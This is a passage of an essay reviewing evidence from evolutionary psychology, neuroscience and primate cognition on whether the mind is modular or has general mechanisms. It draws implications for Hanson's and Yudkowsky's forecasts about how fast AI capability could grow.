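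### What a blank slate could not learn

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. Our ancestors' minds had to enable them to survive and reproduce. A purely general learner could not have done this, they say, because it would have no way to recognize its mistakes. Mating with close relatives is a mistake, and so is letting others cheat you in trade, but no single sign of failure would identify both.

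Some useful facts are also impossible to observe in one lifetime. Under Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, natural selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the helper's loss and B the relative's gain, both measured in chances of reproducing, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours helping when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. But a woman who helps her sister cannot observe whether she has helped too much or too little. Finally, a mind without any guidance has too many options to consider. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences.

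Samuels replies that these difficulties show only that the mind is not a blank slate. A general mechanism, one that works on any subject, can still have innate knowledge of particular subjects. A general reasoner born with an aversion to incest, a rough version of Hamilton's rule and some hints about which options deserve attention would avoid all three problems.

The head start may be even smaller. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, point out that infants prefer to look at roughly face-like patterns and find it rewarding. This bias is not enough to recognize anyone, but it gives infants a lot of practice with faces, and a specialized mechanism may gradually form from that practice. The order of development can also help, since grammar is easier to learn once a child can tell the sounds of the language apart. An engineer could build in a few biases like these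 much more easily than hundreds of finished mechanisms. Woodward and Cowie do not show that such biases are enough for everything people learn, but Cosmides and Tooby's argument holds only if they are not enough.

### Evolution by small additions

Villena sets out another argument, which Carruthers has defended:

1. Evolution constructs biological systems a little at a time.
2. Complex systems constructed in this way need to be modular.
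3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. The human mind is therefore modular throughout.

The argument for the second premise is that if every part affected every other, improving one would usually make the others worse. It goes back to Herbert Simon's 1962 work on complex systems in general. Villena objects that it shows only that the mind has parts that can change separately. Such parts need not be encapsulated or limited to one subject.

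Woodward and Cowie doubt that evolution matches mechanisms to tasks so neatly. It often puts old parts to new uses. Feathers first kept animals warm and later helped them fly and attract mates. The genes that control the development of a chicken's legs also control its wings. In the mind, the processes that identify objects may also help judge depth, and judging depth takes several partly separate mechanisms, so we can't list the things people do and infer one module for each. Some traits also cannot change alone. Natural selection could not easily alter the number of our lungs, for example, because that number depends on genes that make the whole body symmetrical.

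This reuse of parts is a problem for Hanson's forecast of small gains, because improving a shared part may help with every task that uses it.

### Fodor's objection to a mind of modules

Although Fodor made modules famous, he thought massive modularity was absurd. His main objection was that reasoning can draw on anything a person knows. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a cousin might consider the cousin's job, a remark they heard at a wedding and whether their own roof needs repair. A mechanism with access to only one kind of information could not take all of these into account.

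By contrast, Carruthers argues that reasoning must consist of processes that check only a little of what a person knows, because a process that had to check everything would never finish. He loosens encapsulation so that a module may look anywhere in memory, but it follows rules that make it stop after a short search. In a later paper that Villena quotes, Samuels answered that modules are only one way to keep a search short, and that a general reasoner with specialized knowledge could also do it.

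Woodward and Cowie argue that the need to find relevant information counts against massive modularity. If many modules contribute to one decision, something has to choose among their outputs. A fixed order of priority would be too rigid for the variety of decisions people make. A module that could weigh all the others' outputs and decide what to do would itself be a general reasoning mechanism.

Sperber suggests how a mind might work without a central controller. Many modules are ready to act at any moment, but the mind has enough resources for only some of them, and those resources go to whatever is most salient. For example, a man who sees a wet street normally infers that it has rained. But if it is the first of the month, when the council washes the street, the date and the wet street together may remind him of the washing, so he does not infer rain. He avoids the mistake without any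 part of his mind surveying everything he knows. Sperber admits that this is only a vague line of research. It shows that Fodor has not ruled out a modular reasoner, but not that such a reasoner would think as well as people do.

### The four-card problem

The most famous experiments on a module for reasoning use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is false. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, and usually fewer than a quarter get it right.

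Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Around three quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Familiarity does not fully explain the improvement. In experiments Cosmides published in 1989, people did about as well with an invented culture's rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face.

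Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it. She also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." The logically correct choice was now to check the tattooed man and the man eating something else. Most people instead checked the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, either of whom might be a cheat, so the social story had not simply made them more logical.

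Villena describes a rival explanation, that people are good at noticing when somebody breaks any rule about duties or permissions, not only when somebody cheats. The volunteers in Kaufman's article also did well with rules about physical danger, where nobody gains by cheating. This fits the broader explanation, though Cosmides could answer that there is a separate module for danger. A better test would compare deliberate cheating with accidental rule-breaking, since only the first should set off a cheat detector.

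Woodward and Cowie point out that the results show only that people reason differently, and in some ways better, about social exchange. The results do not show that the mechanism responsible is inborn or encapsulated, or that an injury could destroy it and spare everything else. A general reasoner that knew a lot about cheating could give the same answers, so the experiments do not rule out Samuels's library model either.

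### A missing module or a missing book

Samuels thinks the best evidence for a module outside perception and language comes from tests of whether people understand false beliefs. In one test, Sally puts a marble somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds usually know that she will look where she left it. According to the studies Samuels reviews, autistic teenagers and adults often have difficulty with such questions even when their IQs are normal. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually answer correctly although their average IQ is in the 50s or 60s. One explanation is that humans have a module for understanding minds, which autism impairs and Williams syndrome spares.

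Samuels replies that autistic people might lack the relevant knowledge rather than a mechanism. Carruthers objects that they could then learn it from a teacher. Samuels answers that the part of the brain that stores this knowledge might be damaged. His answer is consistent, but it makes a library of knowledge very hard to tell from a set of modules, since each kind of knowledge now has its own store that can fail separately. Woodward and Cowie add that all such comparisons need caution, because a brain that develops with an impairment often reorganizes itself to compensate, so it is not simply a normal brain with one part missing.

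### Problems that no ancestor faced

People also solve problems that did not exist when their brains evolved. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves problems fixed in advance, such as how to spin a spider's web, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A driver improvises when he puts floor mats under the wheels to get his car out of the mud. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that improvisation depends on marking some information as true only in a certain place, at a certain time or in somebody's opinion. The driver can then temporarily treat a mat as a piece of road without changing his general ideas about mats.

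Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, reply that an ability to handle information about any subject in this way is already a general mechanism. They argue that natural selection can fit a specialized mechanism only to a problem that recurs over many generations. Since people often solve new problems, people must also have some mechanisms that are not tied to a particular subject. Such mechanisms would have helped our ancestors, who lived through rapid changes between forest and cold steppe, some of which happened within decades.

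Chiappe and MacDonald cite ravens as an example of general ability in another species. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat on long strings from a perch. To reach it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some birds did so suddenly, without gradual trial and error, and they did not pull up the string when it held a rock. Each movement may have been inborn, but the sequence was new. The general ability could therefore be an ability to combine specialized ones, which a believer in modules could accept.

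Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a mind with only general problem-solving would have been hopeless, but they think motives provide much of the guidance it would need. A hungry child has a problem to solve and can feel when it is solved, but can solve it by crying, copying somebody or making a plan. They identify the general mechanisms with the executive processes of working memory. In studies they review, people with higher g did better on several reasoning problems, including Wason's, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.40. But these correlations, like g itself, describe how people differ, not the mental mechanisms they share.

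### Are the two sides describing the same thing?

In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) argue that the whole debate over modularity comes from confusing levels of description. We can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the molecule responsible for it, and leaving out the taste doesn't make a drawing of the molecule incomplete. Similarly, we can describe a mind as a person with beliefs and wishes, as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, or as brain cells. Pietraszewski and Wertz say Fodor was describing the person, because his modules are the parts of the mind that a person's knowledge cannot reach, while evolutionary psychologists describe the mechanisms. At that level, they argue, the reasoning person is also a set of mechanisms, none of which has access to everything, so massive modularity is almost trivially true.

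They add that it makes little sense to ask how many mechanisms there are, because the number depends on how finely we describe the system. The digestive system is a mechanism, but so is the small intestine, and so are the tiny projections in its lining that absorb nutrients.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that most people on both sides use "module" to mean a mechanism that works on a narrow range of information. This definition is stricter than a mechanism with a function and looser than Fodor's encapsulated reflex. Whether all our mechanisms are narrow or some are broad is a question for experiments, because the theory of natural selection doesn't settle it. We can derive Hamilton's rule from the mathematics of selection and a few further assumptions, but we can't derive a mind made of narrow mechanisms that way. Egeland also points out that Pietraszewski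 and Wertz use "module" in both the functional and the narrow sense. They call massive modularity trivial when it means only that mechanisms evolved, but they also make the substantive claim that general-purpose designs are inadequate.

I think Egeland is right that a real disagreement remains, but Pietraszewski and Wertz's point about counting still weakens Hanson's argument from the number of modules. If the same mind has ten modules or ten thousand depending on how finely we describe it, we can't use the number to predict how AI will progress. Hanson would have to show directly that most possible improvements affect only a small part of what a mind can do.

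Egeland's question about range bears on that claim. Hanson's expectation of small steps is reasonable if every mechanism is narrow and few tasks depend on any one of them, but an improvement to a broad mechanism could have a large effect.

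## Uniform cortex or specialized regions: evidence from the brain

Studying brain tissue can help show whether the mind has any broad mechanisms. If the whole brain uses one kind of circuit, a researcher who understood a small patch would understand much of the rest, but if every region has its own kind, there may be dozens to work out. Most of the debate concerns the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people need for perception, planning and language.

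### One circuit, repeated

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of copies of a single processing unit, the column, a narrow cylinder of cells running through the cortex's full thickness. In his view, all columns process their inputs in the same way, and the visual cortex is visual only because its inputs come from the eyes. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, he saw "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex, which controls movement, and took the same view of the sensory areas. Part of his evidence was that a cylinder about 0.03 millimetres wide seemed to contain roughly 110 neurons wherever anatomists looked.

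Later research has not supported this uniformity, according to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (2022). Even the early counts had an exception in the primary visual cortex of primates, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, where the same cylinder held about 270 neurons. In macaques and marmosets, the branches on which neurons receive signals are small and simple in that area but larger and more complex in areas further forward, where each neuron can presumably combine more inputs.

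Some neuroscientists now defend a looser idea, the canonical microcircuit, which specifies how the layers of the cortex connect without the column's sharp boundaries. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) notes that the wiring diagram comes from cat visual cortex, and that researchers who use it assume the same wiring repeats elsewhere. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) supports the idea only for sensory areas, because the frontal cortex seems to perform different computations.

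Similar anatomy would not prove that regions of cortex work the same way. Circuits that look alike could do different things once experience has adjusted them, just as two computers with identical chips can run different programs. A better test is to give one piece of cortex the inputs that normally go to another.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the procedure. The surgeon damages one of the normal targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cuts the path that brings sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays them to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

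When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded best to lines at particular angles, as patches of normal visual cortex do. The sideways connections between neurons also resembled those of visual cortex more than those of normal auditory cortex. In the auditory relay station, the new fibres grouped by eye, as they would in the visual relay, but *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* reports that the cells kept their usual auditory layout.

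In a follow-up experiment, researchers rewired one side of ferrets' brains and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognized lights as lights after losing the normal visual relay on that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly failed to detect lights in the part of the visual field that side handles, but could still detect sounds.

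Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, object that the task only required the ferrets to detect a light, so it did not show that they could use the new map of angles to see shapes. They argue that auditory and visual cortex already share a basic circuit, so the rewired tissue may have applied its usual computation to a new input. This challenges the idea that brain tissue can take on any function, but it supports a limited version of Mountcastle's proposal. If auditory cortex can handle vision without changing how it works, the two areas must work in much the same way. Sur's team drew the same conclusion, but only for primary sensory areas. Nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had grown into the frontal cortex.

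### The visual cortex of blind people

Early studies of blind people seemed to show an even more flexible cortex. Their primary visual cortex was active when they read Braille, and they made twice as many errors when researchers disrupted the back of the brain with magnetic pulses. Makin and Krakauer doubt that this area had switched to touch. The effects of such pulses spread beyond their target, and in this experiment pulses to the back of the brain impaired reading more than pulses to the brain's area for the reading hand, which ought to matter most for touch. Later work found the activity mostly in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch or sound in sighted people.

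These higher areas seem to keep their functions when their inputs change. One of them responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people and to the feel of a model hand in people born blind. Similarly, cooling a region that hearing cats use to locate sounds made deaf cats worse at locating things by sight, whereas cooling their primary auditory cortex did not affect their vision.

The visual cortex also keeps its original function through disuse. Some children born with dense cataracts did not have surgery until as late as age twelve, yet they could see something immediately afterward and even experienced a common illusion about the length of lines.

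These findings are hard to explain if the cortex starts out blank. They also count against the idea that a specialized region must depend on one sense. The area for bodies is specialized for a problem, and it can work on that problem with information from the eyes or the hands.

### Regions with particular functions

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. People with damage in this part of the brain may be unable to recognize their own families by sight, although they can still tell a cup from a chair.

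Such specialization need not be inborn. In literate people, part of the visual cortex responds especially to written words, but writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for a region dedicated to it to have evolved. Makin and Krakauer cite a study in which sighted adults learned Braille and then used this region when reading by touch.

The differences between the brain's large structures are harder to attribute to training. Most of the cortex has six layers, but the hippocampus is an older kind of cortex with three. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can still talk and reason, but they cannot form lasting memories of new events. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons in a very regular arrangement, with vast numbers of tiny cells sending parallel fibres past much larger ones. *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical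 microcircuit* (2015) quotes the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who contrasted this regularity with the "cerebral jungle" of the cortex. So even if Mountcastle was right about the six-layered cortex, the brain as a whole uses several designs.

### Separating language from reasoning

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language is not a general core of intelligence, even though people often seem to think in words. They review evidence for a double dissociation between language and thought, meaning that either can fail while the other survives. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic and other kinds of complex thinking. In brain scans of healthy people, the regions that respond to sentences are not active during many kinds of problem-solving.

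The evidence from aphasia is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) describes a test in which patients had to discover unstated rules for sorting cards. About 70 per cent of the patients completed at least two of six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients who had lost grammar but still understood words fairly well had good results. Reasoning therefore seems to survive the loss of grammar, but it is less certain that it survives the loss of word meaning. Patients with poor comprehension may instead have misunderstood the task, or their injuries may have reached neighbouring regions that reasoning needs.

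### A network for difficult tasks

The multiple-demand network, which the neuroscientist John Duncan identified and named, is a better candidate for a general core. Its regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes (the front and upper back of the brain), become more active when almost any task gets harder.

Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped the network in 449 people. They contrasted a demanding memory task with an easy one, hard comparisons of shapes and textures with simple ones, and mental arithmetic with listening to stories. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 areas, of which ten formed a strongly connected core that responded to all three demands. Another 17 areas around the core responded less strongly. Individual areas responded somewhat more to one task than another, but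 they mostly became active together.

Brain scans can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. To test dependence, researchers study people with brain injuries. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, examined 80 such patients. They estimated each patient's loss of fluid intelligence by comparing puzzle scores with scores predicted from age and ability before the injury. Then they measured how much of each injury probably lay in the multiple-demand network and how much in the language network.

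Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), while damage to the language network was almost uncorrelated with the loss (r = 0.04). After the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the pattern reversed for a task in which patients listed words beginning with a given letter. This is good evidence that the two networks have different functions. However, damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in loss, and the study excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about the most severe language damage.

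In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) got a different result from 227 patients. On twelve problems from Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, healthy people averaged 8.7 correct answers, patients with left frontal injuries 7.7, and patients with right frontal injuries 6.5. Patients with injuries further back did about as well as healthy people. Whether the multiple-demand network was damaged, and how much, made no significant difference.

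That negative result is weaker than it looks. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had injuries that missed the network, so the comparison group was small. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured damage as the share of the injury that lay inside the network, rather than the share of the network destroyed. A tiny injury entirely inside the network would score 100 per cent, while a huge one that destroyed half the network might score only 30 per cent. Woolgar and colleagues' measure, the volume of damage inside the network, suits the question better.

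The importance of the right frontal lobe has more support. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) gave 247 patients new tests of analogies and logical deductions. Both tests depended on right frontal regions similar to those behind performance on Raven's matrices, and regions further back contributed little. However, listing words and naming the ink colours of printed words depended mainly on the left frontal lobe. The Raven's result is only partly independent of the 2022 study, which included 116 of the 181 patients who took that test. Still, it now seems clear that solving unfamiliar puzzles depends heavily on a limited part of the cortex, though researchers disagree about how far that part extends beyond the right frontal lobe.

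### A general core or a coordinator?

A region can be necessary for many tasks without doing most of the processing in any of them. If a restaurant loses the person who reads out the orders, every dish will suffer, even though that person cooks nothing. Duncan and his colleagues think the multiple-demand network has a somewhat similar role. They argue that its parts have access to different kinds of information, and that the strong connections between them let the brain combine that information into a model of the current task. Other regions still have to recognize faces or understand sentences.

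Several findings fit this account. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) examined 241 patients and linked losses in g to damage in frontal and parietal regions and in the long fibres that connect them. *Category-biased patches encircle core domain-general regions in the human lateral prefrontal cortex* (2025) describes patches of frontal cortex that are biased towards categories such as faces or scenes and surround the regions that respond to every kind of demand. This arrangement would make it easier to pass information between the patches and the general regions. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (2025) reports that the general regions also represent rules differently for sounds and for images.

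The network's activity varies during a difficult task. Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, scanned people as they began a series of hard or easy trials. The network became less active at the start of a hard series, when people were presumably planning for the whole series, and more active once they were carrying out the plan. The network may still contribute to planning, but this result makes it less likely that it is a single system that simply becomes more active when a task needs more thought.

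The evidence favours a coordinator, although nobody yet knows how it works. It may well contain the bottleneck that Kovacs and Conway proposed to explain g. The difference matters to engineers because a copy of the network would be of little use without other systems to supply it with information.

### Human brains and those of other primates

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that human and chimpanzee brains have "pretty much the same architecture" even in fine detail. Neuron counts support him. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 they reported an average of about 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, including about 16 billion in the cortex. This is close to what one would expect of any primate with a brain that size.

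The cell types are similar too. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared individual cells from one area of the cortex in five primate species. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar mixtures of cell types, and only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans. Humans differ more clearly in development. The fatty insulation around nerve fibres in the cortex reaches its adult level around sexual maturity in chimpanzees, but continues to build up after adolescence in humans.

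Larger brains also tend to have more cortical areas. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives a range from about 10 to 15 in small-brained mammals to nearly 200 in humans. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) identified the human areas whose connections differ most from those in chimpanzees and macaques, then looked up their functions in a database of brain-imaging studies. These areas were involved in several kinds of mental activity rather than a single one such as language.

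The multiple-demand network may have changed too. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026) scanned people and two macaques as they moved their eyes through a maze on a screen. Many of the active regions corresponded, but on the side of the frontal lobe the humans had several separate patches of activity where the monkeys had one large patch. The comparison is tentative because only one monkey showed activity in the parietal lobe. It also cannot show what is unique to humans, since macaques are much more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are.

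None of this research has found a new kind of circuit in the human brain, so Hanson has no strong reason to change his mind yet. But these methods could miss an important change, such as a slightly better rule for how human neurons adjust their connections during learning, which counting cells would not reveal. If the differences in connections turned out to improve many abilities at once, they might also count as architectural under Hanson's own definition, which covers a system's most important and least modular features.

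## Abilities acquired from culture

If the human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, its design may not explain why humans do science and chimpanzees do not. Several researchers think culture explains much of the difference. They think people inherit a modest set of abilities for learning and getting along with one another, and acquire most of their distinctively human skills from what earlier generations accumulated.

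### How a store of skills grows

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that cultural evolution did more to make humans dominant than the small genetic differences between humans and other primates. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the book, humans advanced much faster than other species after crossing a threshold very similar to the one Hanson suggested. Henrich gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ate a fern called nardoo and died in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people also ate nardoo, but they knew how to prepare it safely.

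A made-up example shows how a threshold like Henrich's could work. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful skills and passes on half of everything it knows. The total settles at 20 skills, because a generation with 20 passes on 10 and its children discover another 10. In general, the total settles at the number of new discoveries per generation divided by the share of skills lost. If each generation passes on 90 per cent of its skills, the total is 100, and if it passes on 99 per cent, the total is 1,000. Slightly better copying therefore eventually multiplies the total by ten, but getting even halfway from 100 skills to 1,000 takes about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years.

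The fact that people acquire abilities from culture weakens the chimpanzee argument for a sudden jump in AI. A small change in the brain could have had an enormous effect without making any individual much cleverer than their parents.

Natural selection may have made humans better at copying others. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes the proposed adaptations, including imitation and a tendency to follow prestigious people or the majority. Infants will even copy an adult who taps a box before opening it, although the tapping makes no difference. According to the paper, however, most research supporting these adaptations tests for them only indirectly.

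### Tests on apes and two-year-olds

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues proposed that humans evolved special skills for communicating, learning from others and understanding what others think, and that young children use these to acquire their other cognitive skills. This is called the cultural intelligence hypothesis. The rival hypothesis is that a larger brain makes humans better at every kind of thinking. If Tomasello is right, children too young for school should do about as well as apes on problems about objects but better on problems about other people. If humans just have more general intelligence, these children should be equally far ahead on both.

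*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant did sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the ten physical tasks, they had to follow a hidden reward as it moved, compare quantities, or work out where a reward was from a noise. In the six social tasks, they had to copy a solution, use or understand gestures, follow someone's gaze, or recognize what someone was trying and failing to do.

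The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

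These results fit Tomasello's prediction well, but the causal and social averages each depend heavily on a single task. Chimpanzees were much better than children at using a stick to rake in a reward (74 per cent against 23), but this task had only one trial. Children were better at the other three causal tasks, and without the stick task they lead on causality by about 80 per cent to 63. Social learning had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

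Herrmann and colleagues recognized that the causal tasks were a problem for their account. They accepted that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a broader mechanism than a set of social skills, though they suspected it first evolved for understanding people.

Another possibility is that children have better executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and which Kovacs and Conway used to explain g. Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, gave nine tests of these processes to 185 children and 55 chimpanzees. The correlations between tests were low to moderate, and the results could not show whether the tests measured one ability, two or three. Until researchers know that, they can hardly say whether executive processes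 explain the difference between the species.

### Was the comparison fair?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that experiments like this cannot separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Unlike most of the apes in such studies, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. The groups also differed in age (the apes in the 2007 experiment were between 3 and 21) and in how researchers recruited and tested them. Leavens and colleagues compare these studies to early intelligence tests on which recent immigrants to the United States did badly because they did not know the language and customs.

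Their most striking evidence comes from an earlier study by Tomasello's group, in which children did better than eight apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the apes, Chantek the orangutan and Erika the chimpanzee, had grown up in human surroundings, and they did about as well as the children.

Two animals are a small sample, and the apes in the 2007 experiment were used to people, who had fed and cared for them as they grew up. They were also bolder than the children around new objects and people, so shyness is unlikely to explain their low social scores. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, cite a study in which chimpanzees reared by their mothers and chimpanzees reared in a nursery did equally well on thirteen of the tasks. That study does not answer the objection, because a nursery is not a human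 family. If upbringing does explain most of the gap in social scores, the inherited social skills Tomasello proposes matter less and experience matters even more.

The tests may also be too crude. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. Later studies found similar results for lemurs, which are much more distantly related to humans. Schubiger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many of the tasks are too easy to reveal differences, while a few, such as social learning, are too hard for most species. Apes and monkeys also had to learn from a human, whereas the children learned from a member of their own species.

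If the physical tests cannot distinguish a lemur from a chimpanzee, they may also fail to detect a difference between a chimpanzee and a child. The experiment is therefore better evidence that young children learn well from people than that they reason about objects no better than chimpanzees.

### Which abilities go together

Researchers have also used factor analysis to look for a separate social ability. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* compared the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds on fifteen tasks. Both species had a spatial factor. The children also had separate physical and social factors, while the chimpanzees had only one other factor. This seems to support the idea that social skills became a distinct ability in humans.

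Later work complicates this result. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, reanalysed these scores along with others and concluded that a model with several abilities fit both apes and children best. They could interpret the apes' factors using a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's hierarchy. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* describes a newer study in which 48 apes from four species did six tasks repeatedly over a year and a half. Scores on non-social tasks correlated substantially, but scores on social tasks did not correlate with one another or with the non-social scores.

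The headline of Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* overstates this finding. The article quotes researcher Manuel Bohn, who says nobody has built tests specifically for ape cognition, and it notes his caution about the small sample. Apes' scores on the social tasks may be uncorrelated because apes have no single social ability, or because the tasks measure something other than what their designers intended. Either way, correlations describe how individuals differ, as with g in humans, so they could not show that children inherit a separate social mechanism.

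### Mechanisms that people learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role than Tomasello does. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that people acquire mental mechanisms, as well as knowledge, from culture. A cognitive gadget is a specialized mechanism that a child builds through general learning, using information from other people. Her examples include imitation, understanding other minds, and language, abilities that Cosmides and Tooby would attribute to inherited modules.

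The inherited part, which she calls a genetic starter kit, is much like a chimpanzee's with small improvements. Humans are friendlier, pay more attention to other people, and have greater capacities for general learning and executive control. Newborn babies prefer face-like patterns, and they suck harder to hear speech than synthetic sounds of similar pitch. *The cultural evolution of teaching* applies the idea to teaching, which a child might assemble from older abilities such as noticing where a beginner's performance differs from an expert's.

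Reading is the clearest case of a learned mechanism, since the patch of visual cortex that responds to written words cannot have evolved for them. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene attributes this patch to neuronal recycling, in which learning to read repurposes tissue that already helps recognize shapes and objects. The patch is in roughly the same place in readers of very different scripts, probably because that part of the cortex already suits the task.

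Reading also has several of the features that Fodor considered typical of modules. A skilled reader cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, and a brain injury can destroy the ability to read but spare speech and even writing. Yet the history of writing shows that humans did not evolve a reading module. A skill can therefore be fast and automatic and have its own place in the brain without being inherited.

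This does not prove that language or the understanding of other minds develops in the same way. To decide, Heyes asks whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain the ability. If they contain too little, genes must supply the rest. If they contain enough, and the ability varies with what other people teach, culture is the better explanation. The essay *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* describes how this works for imitation, which could arise from simple associations between seeing a movement and making it. A baby could form one by watching her own hand as she opens it. Language is harder, and Heyes, who is not a specialist in it, does not give a final verdict. Critics think her theory is premature and accuse her of using evidence selectively, including evidence from twins about how heritable these abilities are.

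### One learner, many skills

If the cultural account is correct, Hanson could be right that an adult mind has many specialized parts, and Yudkowsky could be right that the ability to learn is important. But the account does not imply that the general learning mechanisms are simple. An engineer who followed Heyes would try to build a strong general learner with a few biases about what to attend to, while one who followed Tomasello would also need to build equivalents of some specialized social skills.

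Heyes's theory also makes the line between architecture and content harder to draw. A gadget is content because a person learns it, but it then changes how they process information. For example, a child who learns to read can then learn history, chemistry and cookery from books. This is one way Lenat could be right that a system learns faster as it gains knowledge.

### Two forecasts for machines

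Both sides can cite the importance of accumulated culture in their dispute over how fast a new learner with little knowledge would improve. Hanson's side can point out that humans needed thousands of generations to gather what they know. Yudkowsky's side can reply that a machine with access to written records would not have to repeat that process.

Content is essential in both arguments, but they differ on how fast a machine could learn it. Suppose a new machine starts with a thousandth of the knowledge it needs and learns faster the more it knows, so its knowledge doubles at regular intervals. It needs about ten doublings, which would give competitors a decade to copy the design or find a better one if each doubling takes a year, but only about ten days if each takes a day. Lenat's claim that knowledge speeds up learning is compatible with either forecast because it does not specify the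 doubling time.

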